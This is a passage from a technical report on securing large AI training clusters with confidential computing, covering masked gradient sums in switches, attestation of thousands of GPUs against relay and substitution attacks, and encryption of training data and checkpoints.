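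The bigger problem is that an attacker who broke into just one switch could collect every summed gradient, because the totals pass back down through every switch in the tree. With a starting copy of the model, the attacker could then rebuild the weights. Switches at the bottom of the tree also handle each GPU's own gradient. Since SHARP's third generation, NVIDIA has let many jobs use the same switches at once, so a trusted switch would also have to keep customers' data separate.

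The attestation this needs isn't ready on Blackwell. Phala, a confidential-computing company, ran confidential workloads across several B300 GPUs joined by NVSwitch, but listed switch attestation as a remaining gap.

### Masks that cancel

Masking keeps the switch out of the TCB. Suppose three GPUs have gradients of 5, 9 and 2 and do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Each GPU adds a secret random number, its mask, to its gradient before sending the result. The masks are 40, 77 and 83, which add up to 200, or 0 modulo 100.

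| | GPU 0 | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5 | 9 | 2 | 16 |
| Mask | 40 | 77 | 83 | 0 |
| Number sent | 45 | 86 | 85 | 16 |

The switch adds 45, 86 and 85 to get 216 and keeps the last two digits, 16, which is the correct total. Nobody can learn anything about the gradient from the 45 alone, because every gradient from 0 to 99 is equally likely to have produced it.

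To make masks that cancel, each GPU generates a random number and sends it to a neighbour. Its mask is its own number minus the one it receives, modulo 100. If GPUs 0, 1 and 2 generate 50, 10 and 33, GPU 0's mask is 50 − 10 = 40, GPU 1's is 10 − 33 = −23, which becomes 77, and GPU 2's is 33 − 50 = −17, which becomes 83.

The switch still ends up with the true total, 16, and the totals are what a thief wants. Chrapek and colleagues fix this by leaving out the last subtraction. GPU 2 adds only its 33 and sends 35, so the switch gets 45 + 86 + 35 = 166 and keeps 66. Every GPU knows the 50 and subtracts it to get 16. Each GPU computes two random numbers to hide a value and one to recover the total, however many GPUs take part. If the random numbers didn't cancel, a run with 100,000 GPUs would need 100,000 subtractions for every value.

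An attacker who broke into one server would get keys that could unmask the totals, but few if any of the other servers' individual gradients. The switches need no new hardware as long as the gradients are integers.

### Why real gradients are harder

Gradients are not integers but floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. If a GPU that keeps three digits adds a mask of 4,560 to a gradient of 0.00123, it gets 4,560, and subtracting the mask leaves zero.

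The GPUs could first convert their gradients to integers by multiplying them by a scale and rounding. They have to agree on the scale in advance, because the switch adds each number separately and can't adjust for different scales. The integers also have to be large enough to hold the total. A 16-bit integer has 65,536 values, so if 1,024 GPUs add theirs together, each can use only 64 values without risking an overflow. With 32 bits, each GPU gets about 4 million values, which is probably enough. But many runs store gradients in 16 bits, and doubling their size cancels the saving from the reducing switch.

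Chrapek and colleagues also designed a scheme for floating-point numbers, which multiplies each gradient by a secret instead of adding one. Suppose two GPUs have gradients of 3 and 4 and the secret is 7. They send 21 and 28, the switch adds these to get 49, and dividing by the secret gives the correct total, 3 + 4 = 7. Both GPUs must use the same secret, because the total could not be recovered from a sum like 3 × 7 + 4 × 5. An eavesdropper who sees 21 and 28 therefore learns that the gradients are in the ratio 3 to 4. The scheme also needs modified arithmetic units in the switch. Chrapek and colleagues give it a weaker security guarantee than their integer version, and offer a safer alternative that loses more precision.

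Masks must also be new at every step, for the same reason that a nonce must never repeat. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (2019) hides model updates in a similar way and lets a trusted authority generate new masks each round. HEAR avoids the traffic of distributing masks by having every process compute new ones from shared keys.

If a worker drops out, the sum is wrong. For example, if GPU 1 in the table fails, the switch adds 45 and 85 and keeps 30, but the correct sum is 7. This is a serious problem for federated learning, where phones or companies train one model together and often drop out. In a training cluster, a failed GPU usually stops the all-reduce anyway. The remaining GPUs need new masks when they restart, but this takes little time compared with the restart itself.

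The hardest problem to solve cheaply is tampering. Anyone who can change the 45 to 55 raises the total by 10 without knowing any of the gradients, and no GPU would notice. One fix is a tag that can be added up too. Each GPU has a fresh secret *s* for each number it sends, and all of them share a secret *Z*. For a masked number *c*, the tag is (*s* − *c*) / *Z*. The switch adds up the masked numbers and, separately, the tags, and the GPUs check that

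total of *c* + *Z* × total of tags = total of *s*.

If *Z* = 3 and the secrets are 60, 98 and 91, the masked numbers 45, 86 and 85 get tags of 5, 4 and 2. The masked numbers add up to 216 and the tags to 11, so the check gives 216 + 3 × 11 = 249, which matches 60 + 98 + 91. An attacker who adds 12 to a masked number must also lower a tag by 4 to pass the check, and can't work out the 4 without knowing *Z*. The real scheme does this arithmetic modulo a large prime.

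A 64-bit tag on every 32-bit number triples the traffic, which is more than a ring all-reduce needs. Chrapek and colleagues know of no such tags for floating-point numbers. Integers may allow a check that adds less traffic. Each GPU multiplies its numbers by secret random weights, adds up the products, and shares the single result over ordinary encrypted links. Applying the same weights to the switch's totals should give the sum of the GPUs' results.

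### How fast HEAR runs

Chrapek and colleagues tested HEAR as a software library that masks data before an all-reduce and unmasks it afterwards. They ran it on Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer with a 100-gigabit network. For large messages of integers, it kept about 80% of the normal all-reduce throughput on up to 1,152 processes. One CPU core could mask 9 gigabytes per second and unmask 18.

In simulated training with floating-point gradients, a step took 31% longer for the image model ResNet-152, which communicates only through all-reduces. Three other models, including GPT-3, slowed by between 3% and about 17%.

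These figures include the overhead of masking but not the gain from a reducing switch, because the floating-point scheme needs switches that don't exist. They also come from CPUs on a network an eighth as fast as today's cards. At 100 gigabytes per second in each direction, masking and unmasking would take about 17 of those CPU cores per GPU. GPUs or network cards would have to generate the masks instead, and nobody seems to have built hardware for that.

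### Heavier homomorphic encryption

Masking is a simple case of homomorphic encryption, in which computing on ciphertexts has a known effect on the encrypted data. In the Paillier system, for example, multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of their plaintexts. Each ciphertext can be decrypted without the others, so the sum of the rest can still be decrypted if a worker is lost. The GPUs can share the decryption key because they all belong to one developer.

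Adding encrypted gradients in the switch is impractical for now because encryption adds too much data and computation. Paillier at least doubles the size of the data, so the switch no longer reduces traffic, and it would have to multiply very long numbers instead of adding short ones. Some more general schemes make small inputs up to 10,000 times larger. *SecureDrive-FL* (2026), a federated system for monitoring drivers, limits this overhead by encrypting only the largest parts of each update and sending the rest in plaintext. That doesn't suit a developer who wants to hide the whole gradient.

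*NET-SA* (2025) splits the work between a switch and a central server, each with its own keys, so that the server receives only masked gradients. Splitting secrets like this is useful when different parties run the two machines, but in a rented cluster one operator runs both.

| Method | Data sent, 32-bit gradients | Data sent, 16-bit gradients | Plaintext in switches? | Detects changes to data in transit? |
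|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs add, over encrypted links | 2 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Attested switch decrypts and adds | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes, unless the switch itself is compromised |
| Integer masks | 1 | 2 | No | No |
| Integer masks with 64-bit tags | 3 | 6 | No | Yes |
| Paillier | At least 2 | At least 2 | No | No |

The table shows how much data each GPU sends, as a multiple of its gradient's size, assuming many GPUs and 32-bit masked integers.

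### Masking on current hardware

On NVLink, a developer can't use masks in confidential mode at all, because NVIDIA blocks multicast whatever the packets contain.

On InfiniBand, switches should be able to add up masked gradients, since SHARP switches already add integers. Masked gradients don't need encrypting again for the network, so the CPU would have half as much encryption to do for each byte. But they would still leave the GPU through the 10-gigabyte-per-second path, and a 16-bit gradient turned into 32-bit integers takes about as long to send as the traffic of a ring all-reduce. Masks would save significant time only for runs that already sum gradients in 32 bits, and those runs would have to go without tamper detection or find a low-overhead way to add it.

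## How can thousands of devices be attested as one machine?

Encryption between GPUs protects a training run only if every device that holds a key is genuine and runs the right firmware. For one server, the developer can check this with a handful of signed reports. A frontier cluster produces hundreds of thousands of reports, and the developer also has to check that they come from the machines doing the training. Nobody seems to have published a complete procedure for this, but NVIDIA, Apple, Google and several smaller groups have built or described most of the parts.

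### Counting the devices

A developer renting 100,000 GPUs in Vera Rubin racks would need about 1,389 racks, each with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Each rack has 18 compute trays, which hold the GPUs, CPUs, network cards and DPUs, and nine trays of NVSwitch chips.

| Device | Per rack | In the cluster (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 100,000 |
| CPUs | 36 | 50,000 |
| Network cards, at one per GPU | 72 | 100,000 |
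| DPUs | 18 | 25,000 |
| NVSwitch trays | 9 | 12,500 |
| Total | 207 | 287,500 |

The count in the CPU row may be too high. A CPU's report describes a confidential virtual machine, so a virtual machine that used both CPUs in a tray would need only one report.

Each device runs several pieces of firmware, and their reference values come from different companies. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* tells customers to record each server's BIOS version, the firmware of its remote-servicing controller, the CPU's TEE mode and microcode, and the GPU's firmware and mode. The server's manufacturer has to supply evidence for most of these.

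The switch trays contain computers too. According to NVIDIA's guide to device attestation, the CPU in a switch tray has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software as the machine boots and signs the record on request. Attestation currently covers the core firmware, drivers and security settings, but apparently not the operating system that the tray loads afterwards.

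The training code needs a separate check, because a CPU's launch measurement covers only the software that a virtual machine boots with. The virtual machine usually downloads the training code later, in a container image. In *C8s*, the measured boot configuration can include a list of permitted images or the developer's public key, and the virtual machine runs only images that are on the list or signed with the developer's private key. A list specifies exactly which code can run, but every code change requires a new list and a new reference value. Engineers change training code often, so signing is more practical, although anyone who steals the private key can run their own code on the cluster.

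Checking 287,500 reports takes little computing. If each report needs ten signature checks that take a millisecond each, one CPU core would finish in about 48 minutes and a 64-core server in about 45 seconds.

Researchers who study networks of small devices, such as sensors, have worried more about this overhead because their devices and links are slow. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (2020) describes their usual solution. The devices form a tree, and each one checks the devices below it and passes a single combined result upwards. *SEDAT* (2021) credits an early protocol of this kind with assessing a million devices in seconds.

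In a tree, a compromised device near the top can falsify the results for everything beneath it. In a training cluster, a compromised rack controller could report 72 fake GPUs as genuine. The developer can easily check every report individually, so a rack controller should only collect the reports and pass them on.

### Why valid reports can describe the wrong cluster

In a relay attack, a genuine device elsewhere signs on behalf of a fake one. Suppose the operator adds a server with no TEE to the cluster. The developer's software asks it for a report and sends a nonce, a fresh random number that shows the report is new. The fake server forwards the nonce to a genuine server running the developer's software and returns that server's report. The signature, the nonce and all the measurements are correct. If the developer then sends decryption keys to the machine that replied, the operator can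 read them.

A connection secured with TLS, the protocol that secures websites, doesn't fix this by itself. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that a valid TLS identity and a valid attestation report aren't enough if they belong to different machines.

An attacker can also combine reports from two genuine machines. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) analyses this attack on systems that pair a CPU's report with a TPM's to prove that a virtual machine is running in a particular cloud. The attacker runs the virtual machine on their own server and forwards only the TPM requests to a real cloud server.

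Sending both devices the same nonce and comparing their measurements does not catch this attack, because the attacker can forward the nonce and servers that boot the same software have the same measurements. Thousands of servers in a training cluster boot identical software, so matching measurements are almost no help in identifying which server produced a report.

In a substitution attack, the operator lets a genuine part pass attestation, then swaps it for one that copies data. The operator could also leave several slots empty or fill them with fakes, and have one genuine GPU sign for every slot.

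### Binding reports to keys

The main defence is to put keys inside the reports. An Intel TDX report has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with anything, and the CPU signs it along with the measurements. The virtual machine generates a key pair in its private memory and fills the field with

user data = hash(nonce, its public key, its devices' reports).

The public key and the devices' reports are too big for the field, so the virtual machine sends them alongside, and the developer recomputes the hash.

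Suppose the fake server tries the relay attack again, forwarding the nonce to genuine server B. B's report contains a hash that covers B's public key. If the fake server passes everything on unchanged, the developer encrypts the job's keys to B, and the fake server can't decrypt them. If it sends its own public key instead, that key doesn't match the hash.

The virtual machine also needs to know that it is sending data to the GPU that signed the report. SPDM makes this possible because the GPU can sign part of the key exchange with a key that its certificate covers. The operator could still forward the whole encrypted session to a genuine GPU somewhere else, but only that GPU could decrypt the data.

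Keeping that session open also prevents the operator from swapping the GPU unnoticed. A replacement doesn't have the session's keys, so it can't communicate with the driver until the driver opens a new session, and the virtual machine should require a new report first. This doesn't work for a network card or switch that the virtual machine has attested without opening an encrypted session, because replacing the device doesn't cut off communication.

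Targon's cloud already uses a version of this on Hopper servers. According to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the virtual machine puts the GPUs' attestation evidence in the user-data field of its CPU report. If attestation fails, the launch stops and the disk stays encrypted.

The CPU signs the field without checking it, so this binding is only as trustworthy as the software in the virtual machine that collected the GPU reports. Targon also requires later reports to come from the same IP address, but this is a weak safeguard against an operator, who runs the network and can assign addresses.

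*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes another way to detect relays, for setups where one program requests a report and a separate background program produces it. A TEE on each side derives a secret key from the machine's hardware. If both TEEs are on the same machine, they get the same key and can decrypt each other's copy of the nonce. If an attacker has forwarded the request to another machine, decryption fails.

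### Mapping the connections

In a multi-GPU server, the developer needs to know that each device is genuine and which devices are connected. NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a manual page for its Protected PCIe verifier, describes how the company does this for Hopper. The software checks all the GPUs, then the NVSwitches, and then the topology, which is the pattern of connections between them. It puts the GPUs into the ready state only after these checks.

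In the sample run published in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the verifier generated one nonce for the eight GPUs and another for the four switches. Each nonce shows that its batch of reports is fresh, but neither links the switches to the GPUs, so the topology check has to do that.

The manual doesn't describe how the check works. A sound version would have each GPU's signed report list the switches it is connected to, and each switch's report list its GPUs. An eight-GPU server has 32 GPU-to-switch connections, and each would appear in two reports. If the operator rewired one GPU to an outside switch, the lists would not match.

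A rack where every GPU connects to all nine switch trays has 648 pairs of GPU and switch tray, and the whole cluster has about 900,000. A computer can compare that many lists in seconds. The developer doesn't need a similar map of the cables between servers if the servers encrypt their traffic end to end, because rerouted traffic is still ciphertext. In that case, the developer mainly needs to know which key belongs to which server.

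Each kind of attack therefore needs its own check:

| Attack | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| Reusing an old report | Fresh nonce |
| Having a genuine server sign for a fake one | Public key inside the signed report |
| Having one device sign for several | Rejecting repeated device identities |
| Swapping a part after attestation | Encrypted session that the new part can't continue |
| Connecting a GPU to an outside switch | Map of connections from signed reports |
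| Running a genuine server in the attacker's laboratory | List of known hardware, or proof of location |

### Genuine hardware in the wrong place

The attack in the last row passes every other check because the server and its keys are real. The attacker wants the server somewhere private where they can physically attack its chips. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can forge its reports.

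A design by Rezabek and colleagues defends against relay attacks by putting a hash of the TPM's public signing key in the CPU's report. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, which ties the virtual machine to a server in that provider's data centre. Rezabek and colleagues proved in a formal model that the design resists relays, and built it on Google Cloud servers with Intel CPUs. They also compare measurements in the CPU's and TPM's reports, but this works less well on AMD's SEV-SNP, which doesn't have registers for recording software loaded after launch.

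The design assumes that the company running the data centre won't tamper with its own servers, since it would lose more by being caught than it could gain. That is reasonable when a small firm rents out servers in a large provider's building. The design doesn't protect a developer who fears the large provider itself. Some operators, or a government pressuring one, may value a frontier model's weights more than the operator's reputation.

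Another option is a list of approved hardware. Every Intel TDX report includes an identifier unique to the CPU, so the developer can reject a genuine chip that isn't on the list. Apple does something similar for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI models on users' private data, which now also uses NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. According to *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data if compromised, software attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's keys isn't enough to forge an attestation.

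A ledger prevents an operator from quietly adding a machine bought on the open market. It doesn't reveal whether someone tampered with a listed machine before or after adding it.

### What NVIDIA has said about racks

Most available tools were built for one server. Intel's attestation service, for example, accepts up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request and returns an overall result and details for each GPU. Intel prefers that customers attest the CPU and GPUs together because a GPU's report doesn't cover the virtual machine that controls it.

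In the abstract for their Confidential Computing Summit talk on 23 June 2026, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) promised to cover the Vera Rubin rack and a multi-node solution for confidential computing, but gave no details. No slides or recording seem to be public.

The abstract lists three problems that the industry still has to solve. One is that companies implement attestation inconsistently, so the developer of a cluster may have to interpret reports from an Intel or AMD CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and another company's network card, each with its own format and conventions. Another is gaps in the standards for attestation policy, the rules for deciding which reports to accept. Without a common way to write these rules, each developer has to write and maintain its own.

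The last challenge is binding separate components into one trusted system to prevent relay and substitution attacks. NVIDIA makes the GPUs, the switches and Vera Rubin's CPUs, so it is better placed than anyone to solve this within a rack. Its engineers still listed binding as a challenge five months after NVIDIA announced the rack, which suggests that the work was unfinished, or at least that the problem wasn't solved across different companies' products.

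NVIDIA has told investors that hardware-level attestation ensures that a Vera Rubin rack is "tamper-proof". That claim is too strong, because attestation doesn't detect a probe on a cable.

Ordinary customers also find attestation difficult. In a survey reported by VentureBeat, 84% of respondents had trouble validating attestation reports.

### How servers could join a run

The published designs can be combined into a workable protocol. Much of the protocol below comes from C8s, which was designed for general cloud software. The protocol adds a membership list because training requires knowing which server holds which part of the model, and a C8s certificate shows only that its holder is some approved workload. "Server" here means a compute tray or an eight-GPU server with one confidential virtual machine.

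1. The developer starts a coordinator in a confidential virtual machine and checks its attestation report by hand. The developer then gives it a signed file with the reference values and the identities of the approved hardware.
2. Each server boots the developer's image. The confidential virtual machine generates a key pair, opens encrypted sessions with its GPUs, and collects reports from every device that can produce one.
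3. The coordinator sends a nonce. The virtual machine puts a hash of the nonce, its public key and the devices' reports in the CPU's report, then sends everything to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator verifies the signatures, looks for revoked certificates, compares the measurements with the reference values, and recomputes the hash. It also rejects devices that appear twice or aren't approved, and checks the map of connections within each rack.
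5. When enough servers have passed, the coordinator signs a membership list. For each server, the list gives its position in the run, its public key and the identities of its devices. The list also has a version number.
6. A key broker encrypts the job's keys to each listed server's public key and sends them out. They include the keys for the training data, the checkpoints and the network between servers.
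7. Servers connect only to peers on the list. Each peer has to prove that it holds the private key that matches its entry.

Steps 3 and 6 together defeat relay attacks because the broker encrypts the keys to a public key that the CPU has signed. Step 7 extends the protection to traffic between servers.

The coordinator and the key broker can be separate programs. In C8s's preferred mode, the customer runs the service that holds the secrets. That service rechecks the server's attestation report before encrypting a secret to the server's public key, and the coordinator only passes on the ciphertext. In a simpler mode, the coordinator fetches the plaintext key from the customer's key-management system and forwards it. This mode works with more existing products, but an attacker inside the coordinator can read each key as it passes through.

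Some of the reports in step 2, perhaps including those from the network cards, may not be available. A developer who can't attest a card has to use the slow path through the CPU.

### Replacing failed servers

Hardware failures constantly change the membership list. If a cluster has 25,000 compute trays and one fails every hour, a tray lasts nearly three years on average, but a 90-day run still has 2,160 replacements.

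If all 100,000 GPUs waited a minute for a new tray to boot and pass attestation each time one failed, the run would lose 1.7% of its time. The developer can avoid most of that by keeping spare trays running and attested. The spares shouldn't get the job's keys in advance, so that an attacker who breaks into one can't steal them. When a tray fails, the coordinator signs a new list with a spare in the failed tray's position, and the broker sends the spare the job's keys.

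The failed tray may still be running and have its keys, so the broker should also issue new network keys to every other server. If encrypting a key to one server takes a tenth of a millisecond, encrypting keys to 25,000 servers takes 2.5 seconds on one core. Training can continue during the switch if the servers briefly accept both the old and new keys.

Replacements could also help an operator steal the model. An operator who can read the memory of one approved tray gets only that tray's slice of the weights. But if the operator can also fake failures and choose the replacements, they could move the tray from position to position and collect a new slice each time. The coordinator should therefore assign spares at random and return a repaired tray only to a position it has held before.

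### Updating firmware and code mid-run

A GPU can't change its firmware without a reset, which wipes its keys. A server therefore has to leave the run to update, then rejoin as a new member. During a gradual update, the coordinator has to accept reference values for both the old and new firmware, and afterwards the developer should remove the old ones. Otherwise an operator could reinstall the old firmware and exploit any bug the update fixed.

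Some firmware updates can't be undone. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a Hopper server with firmware 1.8.0 or later can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. This helps stop attackers from restoring old bugs, but the developer also can't return to the old version if the new one makes training unstable. It makes sense to update a few spare servers and train on them before updating the rest.

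The list of accepted values is itself a target, because anyone who can add an entry can run modified software. C8s requires a signature on every change to the list, and its coordinator lets outsiders fetch the current and previous versions to see which rules it is enforcing. C8s leaves a complete history for future work, so in a training run with frequent updates, an attacker could add a bad entry and push it out of view with two harmless changes.

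### Revoked certificates

Chipmakers revoke certificates when they learn that a key has leaked or that a firmware version is unsafe. If NVIDIA revokes the certificate of one GPU, the developer can replace that tray as it would any other failed tray. But if NVIDIA revokes a certificate shared by a whole generation of GPUs, every tray in the cluster fails its next check.

The developer has to decide in advance what to do if a revocation happens during a run. Continuing exposes the model to the flaw that prompted the revocation, and stopping leaves 100,000 GPUs idle until there is a fix. A cautious developer might save a checkpoint, stop, and delete the job's keys from the servers. One who thinks the flaw is hard to exploit might continue for a few days while updating the firmware.

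The operator controls the cluster's network and could block revocation messages, so C8s uses short-lived certificates instead. A server must attest again to renew its certificate. If it can't, its peers stop accepting its connections when the certificate expires.

If certificates last a day, an attacker with a compromised server has up to a day before the other servers drop it. Renewals for 25,000 trays, spread evenly, come to about 17 a minute. One-hour certificates would need about seven renewals a second, which is still easy, but a one-hour outage at the coordinator or at NVIDIA's revocation service could then stop the run.

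### What repeated attestation can detect

An attestation report describes a machine as it was when the report was signed. Some of the report's contents, such as the GPU's firmware version, stay true until the next reset. The CPU's launch measurement never changes, so a new report contains the same value even if an attacker has since broken into the virtual machine through a software bug.

Intel TDX has extra registers for recording programs that the virtual machine loads after launch. The virtual machine can add to these registers but can't erase anything, so attesting again can reveal a program that isn't on the approved list. Attesting again won't catch an attacker who hijacks an approved program without loading a new one.

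Repeated attestation catches revoked certificates, outdated firmware and replaced devices. Reconnecting for every check would interrupt the long-lived connections that servers keep during a training run. *RealmEye* (2026) reports that attesting over an open connection suits this situation, and that the Internet Engineering Task Force is working on a standard for attested TLS. To attest all 287,500 devices every hour, the coordinator would process about 80 reports a second.

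### Who checks the coordinator?

An attacker who took over the coordinator could add their own server to the membership list, and other servers would send it gradients. C8s acknowledges that someone with its coordinator's signing key could issue fraudulent certificates and impersonate approved workloads. The key wouldn't let them decrypt past traffic or read the memory of other servers. But an impostor in a training run may not need past traffic, because new summed gradients are enough to keep a stolen checkpoint up to date.

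C8s runs several copies of the coordinator for reliability. They all have the same signing key, so an attacker needs to break into only one. A stronger design would use two coordinators with different keys, on CPUs from different manufacturers, and have servers accept only a list that both have signed. One of them could run in the developer's building, where the operator has no access. Targon spreads its checks across several independent validators for a similar reason.

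Servers can also verify each other's credentials before they connect. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that does this while running Gemini models on private data. It is one of the closest published examples of attestation across many accelerators, since the models run on Google's TPUs. But the credentials come from a central Google service that compares each server with Google's own reference values, so a customer still has to trust Google. An outside auditor has reviewed the design, and Google says it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

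Apple's servers also validate other servers' attestations on behalf of a user's device, according to a copy of the contents of Apple's security guide kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents.

For training, each server could check the original reports of the servers it communicates with instead of relying on the coordinator's signature. At 10 milliseconds per report, checking 1,000 peers would take about 10 seconds. A compromised coordinator could then add only genuine servers running approved software, as long as each server got its reference values directly from the developer.

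The coordinator also has to stay online. In C8s, existing certificates keep working while the coordinator is down, but new workloads can't join. An ordinary cloud service can tolerate that, but a training run that loses a tray every hour would stall at the next failure, because the spare tray couldn't get its keys. If every copy of the coordinator failed at once, the signing key would be lost, since it exists only in their memory. The developer would have to start a new coordinator, check it by hand and have all 25,000 trays attest again.

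## How do training data and checkpoints get in and out safely?

A training run reads data from storage and saves checkpoints there. The operator usually runs that storage, so the developer has to encrypt everything before it reaches a disk. Encryption is fast, but it is harder to ensure that the storage returns the newest checkpoint and not an old one.

Cloud providers already encrypt stored data, but this doesn't protect it from the providers themselves. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud, encrypts everything on its dedicated storage clusters at the storage layer, so someone who steals a disk can't read it. But the storage system receives the data before encrypting it, so whoever controls that system could copy the plaintext. A confidential cluster therefore has to encrypt data inside the confidential virtual machine, before sending it to storage.

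### Loading the training data

The developer splits the dataset into chunks, encrypts each one with AES-GCM on its own premises and uploads the ciphertext. It gives the key to the key broker, which releases it to servers that pass attestation. On each server, a loader program inside the confidential virtual machine fetches a chunk, checks its authentication tag, decrypts it into private memory and prepares batches for the GPUs.

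Decrypting the training data takes little computing. Suppose the dataset has 20 trillion tokens of 4 bytes each, or 80 terabytes. Over a 90-day run, the whole cluster reads about 10 megabytes per second, and a single CPU core can decrypt hundreds of times that. Image and video datasets are much bigger, but each server decrypts only its own share.

Much training text comes from the public web, so tampering may worry the developer more than theft. An operator who could edit documents might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. AES-GCM tags let the loader detect an edited chunk, but not necessarily a swapped one. If the loader requests chunk 3 and the operator returns chunk 7, the tag on chunk 7 is still valid.

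One remedy is to build each chunk's nonce from its position in the file, so that a misplaced chunk fails to decrypt. Another is a Merkle tree, in which the developer hashes every chunk, then hashes the hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any chunk changes the root. If the developer puts the root in the signed job configuration, a loader can check any chunk by recomputing the hashes on the path from that chunk to the root. This suits training because loaders read the data in shuffled order. With 80 million chunks of a megabyte each, the path has 27 steps, and the loader needs less than a kilobyte of extra hashes to check each chunk.

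In *CVM-Store*, Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) built a storage system for confidential virtual machines that uses both methods. According to their security analysis, the operator can still see file sizes and which parts of a file a program reads.

### Encrypting a disk

The simplest way to protect checkpoints is to have Linux encrypt the whole disk. The usual cipher mode for disks, AES-XTS, produces ciphertext as long as the plaintext, which leaves no room for an integrity tag. If the operator alters a block, the block decrypts to garbage without an error, and that garbage is loaded into the model. Other disk encryption settings add a tag to each block. Linux's dm-verity feature checks a read-only disk against a Merkle tree but doesn't encrypt it.

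Sommer and colleagues measured how fast each of these reads from one solid-state drive (SSD), in gigabytes per second:

| Protection | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| AES-XTS | 10.3 | 4.1 |
| AES-XTS with SHA-256 tags | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| AEGIS-128, a newer cipher with tags | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| dm-verity | 3.4 | 2.5 |

The confidential virtual machine loses half its speed before any disk encryption, because the data has to pass through a bounce buffer.

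CVM-Store avoids most of this by bypassing the operating system's disk software. It encrypts data directly into the shared buffer, which saves a copy, and it encrypts the next chunks while the drive is still writing the earlier ones. Encryption and integrity checks added less than 1% to the running time, but without the overlap the same work took 70 to 76% longer.

The group also ran a standard checkpoint benchmark with a 105-gigabyte checkpoint of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. CVM-Store saved it at 6.5 gigabytes per second, the same speed as Linux's ordinary file system, and loaded it at 11.5, within 2.3% of the alternatives. Saving was close to the drive's top write speed, but loading was slower than its top read speed of roughly 14 gigabytes per second. This is the best available measurement of encrypted checkpointing, but it covers one server with one local drive and doesn't include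 the path from the GPU. Nobody seems to have published a measurement for a whole cluster.

### Where the checkpoint keys live

A checkpoint must remain readable after the machine that wrote it shuts down. The key that encrypts a confidential virtual machine's memory is lost at shutdown, and the replacement machine may run on a different server. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* therefore calls for a long-lived secret that different machines can share. The developer can keep this secret where the operator has no access, in a hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them.

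The module can't encrypt terabytes of data, so systems use key wrapping. Each server generates a random data key and uses it to encrypt its part of the checkpoint, called a shard. The key broker then encrypts, or wraps, the data key with the master key, and the server stores the wrapped key next to the shard. After a crash, the replacement server attests and sends the wrapped key to the broker, which returns the data key. When the master key changes, the data keys must be wrapped again, but the shards don't need to be re-encrypted.

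Each shard should have its own data key, for the same reason that network cards should share keys only in small groups. The operator already has the ciphertext of every shard, so if one key decrypted the whole checkpoint, an attacker who broke into a single server could recover the entire model.

With this arrangement, a crashed run can't resume if the broker is offline, and a developer who loses the master key loses every checkpoint.

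### Saving a trillion-weight model

Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion weights on 8,192 GPUs. For each weight, the checkpoint holds 2 bytes for the bf16 value, 4 for a full-precision copy and 4 for each of the optimizer's two running averages. At 14 bytes per weight, the checkpoint is 14 terabytes, or 1.7 gigabytes per GPU.

| Stage | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from GPU to private memory, encrypted in transit | 10 GB/s per GPU | 0.17 seconds |
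| Encrypt for storage, one core per GPU | 4.2 to 13.9 GB/s per core | 0.1 to 0.4 seconds |
| Write to one local SSD in each eight-GPU server | 6.5 GB/s per server | 2.1 seconds |
| Write to shared storage instead | 1 TB/s in total | 14 seconds |

The encryption row gives a range because the measurements used different processors and block sizes. Sommer's group measured 4.2 gigabytes per second for AES-GCM on an AMD server with 4-kilobyte blocks, and Asad and Grunseid measured 13.9 on an Intel server.

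Storage is the limit, since it would have to accept 82 terabytes per second to keep up with the GPUs. Training needs to pause only while the checkpoint is copied off the GPUs. The servers can then encrypt it and write it to storage while training continues.

Introl's vendor article *AI-Optimized Storage* gives a rate of 155 checkpoints a day for 16,000 accelerators, or one every nine minutes. At that rate, the encrypted copies would pause the run for about 26 seconds a day. If training stopped for the whole save, each save would have to finish within 28 seconds to keep the overhead below 5%, and the storage would need to write 500 gigabytes per second, with or without encryption.

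### When encryption becomes the limit

Loading a checkpoint quickly depends on spreading the reads across the cluster's 1,024 servers, which hold 8,192 GPUs. Some training software instead has one machine read the checkpoint and pass the pieces to the others, which is convenient for small models. With ordinary AES-XTS disk encryption, a confidential virtual machine reads 4.1 gigabytes per second, so a single reader would take 57 minutes to load a 14-terabyte checkpoint while every GPU waited. If each server reads its own 14 gigabytes, loading takes about 3.3 seconds. A single reader is also a security problem, since that machine needs the keys to every shard.

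Encryption also becomes the bottleneck if storage can supply more than 10 gigabytes per second to each GPU. Outside confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage moves data between storage and GPU memory without going through the CPU. GPUDirect Storage presumably doesn't work in confidential mode, which blocks GPUDirect RDMA, because both need an outside device to reach GPU memory.

The encrypted path carries at most 80 gigabytes per second for eight GPUs, and six SSDs like the one in Sommer's tests can together read faster than that. Filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200 takes 18 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second per GPU, compared with 3.5 seconds at the 51.6 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured with confidential mode off.

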